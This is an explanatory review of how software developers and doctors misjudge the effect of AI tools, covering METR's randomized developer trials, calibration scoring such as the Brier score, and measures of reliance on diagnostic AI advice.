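# Perceived and actual human performance with AI tools: evidence from software developers and doctors

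## What is compared, and how it is measured

People who work with AI tools form beliefs about how much time the tools save them, how much more they finish, and how often the answers they reach with AI are right. Researchers have compared such beliefs among software developers and doctors with measurements of their work, and have often found a mismatch. Many people overestimate how much AI helped them, though some judge it about right and others underestimate it.

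A developer might fix a bug in two hours with a coding assistant and estimate that it would have taken two and a half hours without it. A doctor might examine a photograph of a skin lesion, read a diagnostic program's suggestion, diagnose melanoma and feel 90% sure. Both would believe that AI helped. Nobody can check the developer's belief without knowing how long the same developer would have taken to fix the same bug unaided, and nobody knows that. The doctor's diagnosis is easier to check because a biopsy will confirm or refute it, but the biopsy won't show whether the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

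### Three separate errors

A developer may misjudge how AI affects their work. The perceived effect is how much a person expects AI to change their speed, output or accuracy, or believes afterwards that it did. The measured effect is the measured difference between work done with AI and work done without it.

The doctor may misjudge how accurate her answers are when she uses AI. If she feels 90% sure in each of a hundred such cases but is right in only 70, she is overconfident, regardless of how much the program contributed. She may also misjudge how much the AI influenced her. For example, she may recall that the program only confirmed her view, when she had been leaning towards diagnosing a harmless mole until she saw its suggestion.

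One person can make any of these errors without the others. Suppose a doctor gets 60 of 100 cases right alone and 75 right with software. She correctly believes that the software adds 15 percentage points to her accuracy. But her average confidence when using it is 95%, which is 20 points too high. She also says she made up her own mind almost every time, although the log records 30 answers that she changed after seeing the software's.

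To judge the effect of AI, researchers need to know how the same person would have done on the same task without it. The person never observes this, and repeating the task does not reveal it, because a developer who has already found a bug finds it faster the second time. Researchers therefore compare averages over many tasks or many people, and their results describe groups. An average effect of zero could mean that half the developers worked faster and half worked slower, so it cannot show that a particular developer is wrong about how AI affected their work on a particular task.

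To judge the accuracy of AI-aided answers, researchers need only the correct answers, which can be expensive to obtain (a biopsy, a year of follow-up). To show that AI made doctors overconfident, they also need a comparison with doctors working without AI, who may be just as overconfident.

### The tools

Code completion proposes the next few lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions in its own window, and the developer copies whatever looks useful. Coding agents work more independently. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe one in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). This agent, part of the code editor Cursor, can search and edit files, run commands, ask the user for details and debug its own work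 without constant input. The time spent on a task becomes ambiguous with an agent, because the developer may wait for it, watch it or do something else while it runs.

In medicine, image-reading software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph, or gives a probability of disease. Language models take a written description of a case and return a diagnosis or a list of possible ones, sometimes with sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, CORA, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and shows the physician the passages its answer cites.

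### How researchers obtain the two figures

Researchers measure the perceived effect by asking people about it before or after the work. A forecast is made before the work, ideally before the person knows whether AI will be available, so how the task went cannot influence it. A retrospective estimate draws on experience, but the person must still imagine how the work would have gone under the other condition. Forecasts and estimates can also differ in scope. Becker and colleagues asked for a forecast on every task and one overall estimate at the end of the study, so a person's answers could be inconsistent even if they had not changed their mind.

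The most reliable way to measure AI's actual effect on performance is to randomly assign which people use it, or which tasks they use it for. This removes selection effects, the distortions that arise when the people or tasks with AI differ systematically from those without. For example, developers who choose for themselves might use AI for the easier tasks, and a comparison of finishing times would then make it look more helpful than it is.

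Becker and colleagues randomized by task. Developers listed real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. The forecasts and task list came first because a developer who already knew that AI was available might have split the work into smaller pieces or chosen different work, and the two sets of tasks would no longer have been comparable. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill largely cancel out, though a developer could still learn a technique from the AI on one task and use it unaided on a later one. Developers could also choose not to use AI when it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of allowing AI, which is not quite the same as the effect of using it.

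Randomization by person assigns some participants to a group with AI and the rest to a group without it, which eliminates carry-over. However, people differ greatly in skill, so the trial needs more participants to detect the same effect. Each participant also works under only one condition, so their opinion of how much the tool helped has to rely on memories from outside the trial.

Doctors often take part in reader studies, in which they judge a fixed set of images or cases with known correct answers. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions in dermatology. The physicians first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and kept or revised their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that some of this rise may come from reconsidering the answers, since no group did so without CORA. Written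 cases also lack the interruptions and consequences of a clinic.

Surveys reach far more people at little cost, but they measure only the perceived effect, and people with strong feelings about AI may be more likely to respond. Survey questions may ask about time saved, output, or the value of that output, and one respondent can honestly give a different figure for each.

Activity records are logs that work software produces automatically, such as code submissions, review times or minutes spent in a patient's record. They do not depend on memory, but they may not measure what matters. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can increase the number of lines written merely by making code wordier, and the number of submissions when developers split the same work into smaller parts. Unless the tool was assigned at random, comparisons between users and non-users are also subject to selection effects,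 because keen adopters may already have been more productive.

### Time, speed and value

Trials with developers usually report a ratio of times:

change in completion time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

A negative figure means faster work. For the developer with the bug, if the guess of two and a half hours is right, the change is 2 ÷ 2.5 − 1, or −20%. Speed is the inverse of time, so 20% less time means 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the speed, and the developer fixes five such bugs in ten hours instead of four. Halving the time doubles the speed, and taking 25% more time reduces the speed to 0.8 times what it was.

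Changes in speed and changes in time are easy to confuse in conversation. Someone who says "I am 20% faster" is claiming to take about 17% less time, and someone who says "twice as fast" is claiming to take 50% less. Becker and colleagues note that they mildly abuse language when they use "speedup" for a percentage change in time.

The difference between belief and measurement is the perception gap:

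perception gap = perceived effect − measured effect

The perceived and measured effects must be in the same unit, and the gap between them is in percentage points. For work time, the simplest convention is to count time saved as positive, so that a positive gap means people overestimated the help. If developers believe they saved 20% of their time but actually saved 5%, the gap is +15 points. If they actually saved 35%, the gap is −15 points, and they underestimated the help. The gap can exceed the perceived effect when the measured effect has the opposite sign. In METR's trial, developers believed they had saved 20% of their time but took 19% longer, a gap of 39 points.

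The size of the gap between perceived and actual performance depends on the unit. If developers believe they cut their time by 50% but actually cut it by 20%, the gap is 30 percentage points. Measured as speed, they believe they worked 100% faster but actually worked 25% faster, so the gap is 75 points. Gaps from two studies are comparable only if both used the same unit.

Time saved also does not measure the value of the work produced. If writing code takes up a quarter of a developer's week, a 20% saving on it frees 5% of the week, and the value of that time depends on how the developer uses it. People sometimes use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a small script or a chart for a presentation. The time saved can look enormous compared with doing such a job by hand, even though the job's value was too low to justify doing it that way. A developer may instead take as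 long as before but deliver better-tested code, and the finishing time would not show that improvement.

### Scoring confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated doctor is right in 70% of the cases in which she says 70%, and in 90% of those in which she says 90%. The simplest summary compares two averages:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

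A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Because the result is an average, it can be zero even when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a doctor states 90% confidence in half of her cases and 50% in the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both. Her average confidence is also 70%, so her overconfidence is zero, but a colleague couldn't use her stated confidence to decide which diagnoses to double-check.

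A finer method scores every answer separately. Code a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and write confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, squares the distance first:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better on both measures, and the squaring determines whether people score better by reporting their confidence honestly. For example, suppose two readers of medical images are each right 70% of the time. The honest reader always reports 70% confidence, while the boastful reader always reports 100%.

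The honest reader is 0.3 away from the outcome on the 70% of answers that are right and 0.7 away on the 30% that are wrong, so their mean absolute error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The boastful reader is 0 away when right and 1 away when wrong, so their mean absolute error is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. With squared distances, the honest reader scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the boastful reader still scores 0.30.

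| Reader | Share right | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | always 70% | 0 points | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Boastful | 70% | always 100% | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.30 |

By mean absolute error the boastful reader looks better calibrated. The Brier score ranks the two correctly.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. For a reader who is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c*, the mean absolute error is *p* + *c*(1 − 2*p*). Because this is a straight line in *c*, a reader who is right more than half the time gets the lowest error by stating complete confidence, and one who is right less than half the time by stating zero confidence. The Brier score for the same reader is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so the reader does best by stating their true probability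 of being right.

Another defect of mean absolute error is that it changes with accuracy even when calibration is perfect, which distorts comparisons between groups of different accuracy. A reader who always states the true probability *p* of being right has an average error of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.50 when *p* is one half. If a tool raises such a reader's accuracy from 30% to 50%, and the reader's confidence rises to match, the error increases from 0.42 to 0.50. The Brier score also rises, from 0.21 to 0.25, but the whole increase is in the term *p*(1 − *p*), which researchers can subtract. The defect matters in practice because *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used mean absolute error for doctors' confidence.

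Neither score corrects for poor raw data. For example, when doctors rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, a rating of 4 becomes 0.75, even though a doctor who chose 4 did not claim to be right 75% of the time.

### Measuring how far the AI swayed a decision

Research on advice predates AI assistants. In the judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that studies using this framework typically measured how much advice the judge accepted. Acceptance is the wrong measure of success when some of the advice is bad, because the judge should reject that advice.

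*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of how often people accept an AI's answer, neither of which depends on who was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. The two can differ widely. If a doctor initially agrees with the AI in 80 of 100 cases and adopts its answer in 10 of the other 20, the agreement fraction is 90% and the switch fraction is 50%.

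Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates that do. The person must commit to an answer before seeing the advice and then give a final one. Without the initial answer, Schemmer and colleagues argue, nobody can tell whether a wrong final answer came from a person whom the AI talked out of the right one or from a person who would have failed anyway. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes the rates out as sums over cases, which in words are:

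relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI right and the final answer right ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the AI wrong and the final answer right ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both should be high. Low relative AI reliance means that people ignore good advice. Low relative self-reliance points to automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong advice where their own judgement or the available evidence would have been right. The physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied had a relative AI reliance of 64.3% and a relative self-reliance of 64.6%, from these counts:

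| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |

The table covers 219 of the study's 736 decisions. In the rest, the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong at the start, and Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. When the person and the AI agree and the answer stands, no one can tell which of them the person relied on. When they agree and the person then changes the answer, it is doubtful whether the change counts as reliance. Chanda and colleagues count 23 changes from right to wrong. Wrong advice accounts for 17 of them, so the other six came after CORA had also given the right answer.

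The exclusions leave few decisions to analyze. The relative self-reliance of 64.6% is based on 48 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4%. Measuring this rate requires cases where the AI gives wrong advice. An accurate AI produces few of them, so it yields less evidence about how people handle its mistakes.

A low rate does not always mean poor judgement either. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random, a person could not tell when to overrule it, and the best policy would be to always follow whichever party is right more often. The counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If the physicians had always copied it, they would have scored higher than the 82.6% they achieved, but their relative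 self-reliance would have been zero.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds limited research on whether the competing approaches agree or remain valid across fields. Researchers also use different terms for the same behavior. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, for example, is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

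Both rates describe what people did. To learn whether people *misjudge* the AI's influence, researchers must also ask them how much it swayed them and compare their replies with the record of changed answers. Even a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that people misjudged the influence, since they may know that they followed the AI.

### Self-assessment before AI assistants

People judged their own accuracy poorly long before AI tools arrived, and doctors are among the groups researchers have studied most closely. Studies of doctors working without AI provide a baseline for confidence, though they cannot show the perceived effect of AI. If doctors using AI were overconfident by 20 points, for example, that could be an increase from 5 points without it or a decrease from 30.

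*Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti et al., 2005) studied 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Each participant read two- to four-page synopses of nine difficult cases, from a set of 36, and listed possible diagnoses for each. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis. To measure confidence, the study asked participants to rate how likely they would be to seek help at that point.

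Friedman and colleagues found that confidence and correctness were only mildly aligned. The overall kappa was 0.314, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alignment did not clearly improve with experience, with a kappa of 0.349 for students, 0.227 for residents and 0.285 for faculty.

In every group, most mismatches between confidence and correctness were cases of underconfidence, in which people were inclined to seek help for a diagnosis they had already made correctly. Overconfidence accounted for 41% of mismatches among residents, 36% among faculty and 25% among students. Later authors often cite this experiment as evidence of overconfidence, but it supports that claim only in part. It does show that doctors cannot reliably judge when they need help.

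Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists in the United States two easier and two harder cases, and released the information in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive tests. The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. If the scale is read as a percentage, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and about 58 on the harder ones. More confident doctors also requested fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could lead them to skip a test that would have exposed the error.

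Even doctors who are overconfident on average can be more confident when they are right, which could help a colleague judge how far to trust a diagnosis. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 113 internal medicine residents were clearly more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones.

The direction of the error depends on the task and on who performs it. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, participants matched images to biopsy-supported diagnoses, and medical students were the most overconfident group. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, however, students had the smallest share of overconfident mismatches. The clinicians in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* were confident in both their right and wrong answers when they interpreted statistical results.

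By contrast, *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a national survey about the rules for declaring brain death, found that anaesthesiology residents were underconfident. They answered 80.9% of the items correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident, a gap of 16.7 points. About half of them still gave at least one wrong answer with confidence.

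## The METR trials with experienced open-source developers

METR has run two randomized trials with people who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. In the first, from February to June 2025, AI slowed developers down, although they believed it had sped them up. METR began the second in August 2025, when the tools were better. Its results suggest a speedup, but METR considers them weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

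### How the first trial worked

Becker and colleagues recruited developers through professional networks, online forums and the contributor lists of popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 51 who filled out a survey, about 20 had enough experience and time, and 16 supplied the final data. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. The average project was about ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code and high standards for contributions.

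Before the coin flip, developers listed and forecast tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Where possible, they split tasks that would take more than two hours. On AI-allowed tasks they could use any AI tool, and on no-AI tasks they could use a search engine but not generative AI.

METR gave the developers Cursor Pro subscriptions and trained each of them in a half-hour call, where they practised prompting the agent and accepting and undoing its changes. Most then used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest coding models at the time. Before the trial, 93% of the developers had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor.

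The developers recorded their screens while they worked and usually submitted the finished code to a colleague for review. They then reported how long they had actively worked on the task, including time spent on any fixes the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour, with no bonuses for finished tasks, because bonuses might have tempted them to split up the work or lower their standards. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them AI-allowed and 110 no-AI, and the average task took two hours.

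An exit survey asked how much AI had changed the time these tasks took. Developers answered with a speed ratio, where 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 meant half as fast, and 1 meant no change. Someone who thought AI had saved a fifth of the time had to enter 1.25. Entering 1.2 by mistake would change the implied time saving by only a few percentage points, which is small compared with the gap METR found.

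### What developers believed and what METR measured

Before starting work, developers forecast that AI would cut completion time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The table applies each figure to a task that takes 60 minutes without AI.

| Figure | Change in completion time | Time for a 60-minute task |
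|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers thought that AI had cut an hour's work to about 48 minutes, when it had increased it to about 71. After weeks of experience, they had lowered their estimate of the time saved by only four percentage points, from 24% to 20%, although the initial estimate was 43 points too high.

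The experts predicted the result less accurately than the developers did. METR gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists a description of the projects, the developers and the design. Most were offered up to $50 for an accurate prediction, and about a third up to $100. None of them was judging their own work, so the feeling of working with an AI tool cannot have produced their error. They may have relied on what they already knew about AI, such as earlier trials that had found speedups on simpler tasks.

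The evidence that developers overestimated how much AI helped them is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. The interval for the measured effect comes close to zero, and a few unusual tasks might have made it include zero. But even if AI made tasks take only 2% longer, the low end of the interval, the developers would still have been wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) therefore considered making the overestimate the headline of its main chart, and thought this finding was more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. It chose the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and did not want to play down a surprising result.

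### How METR arrived at 19%

A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. Random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Developers had expected those tasks to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for tasks in the no-AI group. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but it inflates the 34% figure.

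Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression:

log(*T*) = α + β × *AI* + δ × log(*F*) + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. α is a constant, δ measures how strongly actual times rise with forecast times, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β compares times with and without AI for tasks that developers had expected to be equally long. Because the equation uses logarithms, β is the logarithm of a ratio of times, and the proportional change in completion time is *e*^β − 1. METR's result corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

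Simple division gives a rough version of the correction. The AI-allowed tasks took 1.34 times as long as the others, but developers had expected them to take 116 ÷ 106 = 1.09 times as long anyway, and 1.34 ÷ 1.09 is about 1.22. The regression makes the adjustment task by task and gives 1.19. The forecasts don't have to be accurate for this to work, because a developer who always guessed half the true time would still have shown which tasks were longer. The coin flip could not influence the forecasts because developers made them beforehand.

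The logarithms also limit the influence of a few very long tasks. That influence worried Domenic Denicola, a participant and the only active maintainer of jsdom. He spent more than four hours each on a performance problem he had expected to take 30 minutes and a batch of tests he had expected to take an hour. He could use AI on both, and he wondered whether METR had just been unlucky in the random assignment of tasks. But he had also misjudged tasks without AI, in both directions. One bug took six minutes instead of 20, and one infrastructure job took 90 instead of 60. He decided to trust the average over all the developers.

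The developers reported their own times, so rounding up the times for AI-allowed tasks could have produced a false slowdown. METR therefore repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings. For the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the self-reports. The developers had evidently kept track of the time they spent, but they misjudged how it compared with the time they would have needed without AI.

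Other analysis choices changed the estimate little. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial, METR used the average time for fixes after review. When it instead assumed a full hour of fixes in one condition and none in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour. Some developers also did not finish all their assigned tasks, which could have left one condition with easier tasks. Among those who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.

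### Forecasts for individual tasks

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks where AI was allowed and 0.59 for tasks where it was not. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

The developers also had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected to save the most time, a third or more. They lost more time on tasks where they had expected to save less. Their ranking of the tasks was therefore informative, but they overestimated the savings overall. This is plausible because developers don't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. They can notice that the agent handled one task better than another, but they can't tell from that whether either was faster than working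 alone.

The effect also varied between developers. METR estimates that AI slowed three quarters of them and that the rest worked at the same speed or faster. These individual estimates are rough because some developers contributed fewer than ten tasks.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues had labellers classify 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours after discarding faulty recordings. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, and they were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting about 4%. The labellers began with shorter recordings, so these shares may not hold for long tasks.

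METR then examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. It found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten.

One of the five proposed causes of the slowdown is over-optimism about AI. The developers could ignore AI whenever it didn't help, but they believed it was saving them time, so they kept using it. If they had known it was slowing them down, and had cared only about speed, they would have stopped using it and finished no later than without it. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the results and solved it himself.

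The other four concern the setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left little for AI to add. They lost more time on the kinds of task they had rated themselves experienced in, and on tasks they could do from memory. AI seemed more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps, such as saving a change) thought it had saved him three hours. The projects were also large, and several developers complained that the agent edited unrelated parts of the code.

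Developers lost time on unreliable output even when they threw it away. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Finally, much of what a maintainer knows is not written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay for an unusual case of compatibility with older data, but the model had no access to that information.

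Domenic Denicola's experience fits most of this. The agent did not follow the conventions in neighbouring test files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his prompts. Sometimes it produced three or four good tests in a row and then made a bizarre mistake. A Gemini model would not implement one web feature without adding a constant that is not in the official specification. He later called AI "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup". He had enjoyed getting the agent to do repetitive work, which became a kind of game. On the no-AI tasks, he had just written code without distraction.

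METR warns that the trial was too small for firm comparisons between subgroups, so the five factors are tentative explanations. They also explain the slowdown better than the developers' belief that AI had sped them up. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, what caused the perception gap, and Rush replied that the work did not fully address that question.

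### Objections to the first trial

METR's sample of 16 developers was small and not chosen at random from all developers. The 246 tasks were enough to detect a slowdown among these 16, but the interval mostly reflects variation between tasks. It became somewhat wider when METR also allowed for the chance of having recruited different developers. Becker and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to most programmers, and they think AI may greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial's realism is a strength, and Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised it for testing current tools when many studies of AI relied on older models.

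Another objection is that most of the developers were new to Cursor and might have sped up with practice. METR found no sign of this in the range it could observe. Developers who had used Cursor before lost about as much time as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Only one developer reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that person worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and the average effect for the two was roughly zero. Domenic Denicola, who was new to agents himself, thinks they are easy to learn and doubts that inexperience explains much. But two people are too few to show what heavy users gain, and heavy users may have been the least willing to join a trial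 that took AI away for half their tasks.

The objection about scope is harder to dismiss. METR fixed the list of tasks in advance, but not how much work a developer did on each one. One participant admitted that he would not have worked so hard on his Python tooling without AI. For each hour they had forecast a task would take without AI, developers also wrote 47% more code when AI was allowed. If all the extra code had been useful work, they would have taken 1.19 ÷ 1.47 = 0.81 times as long for the same amount of work, a saving of 19%, close to their own estimate of 20%.

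There are good reasons not to read the figure that way. The difference in code is not statistically significant (p = 0.16), AI often writes wordier code for the same function, and some of the lines came from programs that generate files automatically. Developers who said AI had widened their tasks lost less time than the others, although extra work should have made them slower. In the exit survey, METR asked developers about time, not about how much they had produced. METR seems right to list scope among the factors it could not settle.

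The developers may have accepted a loss of speed because AI made the work easier. Some said that the work took less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Comfort could explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down, but not why they said it made them faster, unless people mistake less effort for less time, which is a question for laboratory research.

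The 20% estimate also depends on a single question, asked in exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. By then, memories of individual tasks had presumably faded. Developers rated their effort after each task, but METR didn't ask them at that point how AI had affected the time taken, so the trial can't show whether immediate estimates would have been more accurate. The forecasts don't have this problem, because METR collected them before each task began, and they were off by 43 percentage points. The timing of the exit interviews therefore makes it less certain how much developers learned from experience, but doesn't weaken the finding that they expected too much from AI.

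A final objection is that the experiment itself may have contributed to the slowdown, because several developers said that taking part had led them to use AI more than made sense. METR compared developers who used AI as they normally would with those who experimented with it or used it as much as possible, and found no clear difference in the slowdown.

### The repeat in late 2025

Coding agents improved quickly during 2025, and tools such as Claude Code and Codex could do more of a task alone. In August, METR began a larger trial to see how the effect had changed. It published the outcome in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which explained why the researchers no longer trusted their method.

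The design was much the same as in the first trial. Developers described their tasks in advance, METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and the developers recorded their time. Ten of the 57 participants had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR paid them $50 an hour.

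| Group | Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, a task that took 60 minutes without AI took about 49 minutes with it, and for the new ones about 58. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten developers, and METR says its data are only very weak evidence for how much the effect has grown.

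The new developers' result also fits poorly with METR's explanation of the first trial. If AI was less useful on large, mature projects, developers on smaller and newer ones should have gained more, but their measured gain was smaller. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Why METR distrusts the repeat

Random assignment makes two sets of tasks comparable, but it cannot correct for the tasks and people that never entered the trial. An increasing share of developers told METR that they would not do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. One participant in the first trial said they were torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. METR was probably losing the developers who expected the most from AI. It had also cut the hourly rate from $150 to $50,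 so developers received less compensation for working without the tools.

In METR's (2026) survey, between 30% and 50% of participating developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours without it.

Withholding even one task can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours alone and two with an agent. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will find no effect. Even if the developer includes all ten, a regression like the one in the first trial would show a saving of only about 21%, because it gives every task equal weight regardless of length.

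Some tasks were also left unfinished after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones would take less time on average, and the study would underestimate how much AI helped. Developers' forecasts can correct for part of this bias, but only where they anticipated the difficulty.

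Task times became harder to measure. In the first trial, developers mostly worked on one task at a time, but by late 2025 some started an agent on one task and worked on something unrelated while it ran. A developer who ran two tasks side by side for an hour could report either an hour or half an hour for each, so the measured time per task could differ by a factor of two. METR considers its times unreliable for people who work this way. They may also gain the most, since an agent's main benefit may be that several can run at once. The trial may miss that benefit because it looks at tasks separately.

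METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This conclusion depends on developers having held back the tasks on which AI helps most. They probably did withhold tasks with larger savings than the rest, even if those savings were smaller than they imagined. In the first trial, developers were wrong about even the direction of the average effect, but they ranked their tasks fairly well by how much AI would help, and it slowed them least where they had expected the most from it.

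A reanalysis of the public data supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup over all the tasks. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. TFD also calculated that the overall speedup would be 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and AI would have helped them about as much as it helped those at the top of the observed range. These estimates are exploratory. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no measure of uncertainty. Even the 20% estimate, which rests on assumptions that favour a large effect, is far below the tenfold saving that the developer with the 20-hour tasks described.

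### Which tasks count

Withheld tasks also make it unclear which tasks a speedup should refer to. METR (2026) later separated three measures: the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they choose once they have AI, and the increase in the value of their work.

Suppose an engineer produces four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each of which takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of coding but doesn't speed up writing. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, the day now yields four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 50%. The increase in value lies somewhere between the two figures and depends on how well extra code can substitute for extra documents.

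The range widens as AI improves. In a second example, AI cuts a code change from five hours to one. The speedup is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and value increases by 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them take much less time.

The order of the three measures depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task. METR acknowledges that people divide their time according to how much they *think* AI helps, and that the order could reverse if they are wrong enough. Someone who overestimates AI's help with coding would do more coding than is worthwhile, much like the developers in the first trial who kept using a tool that slowed them down.

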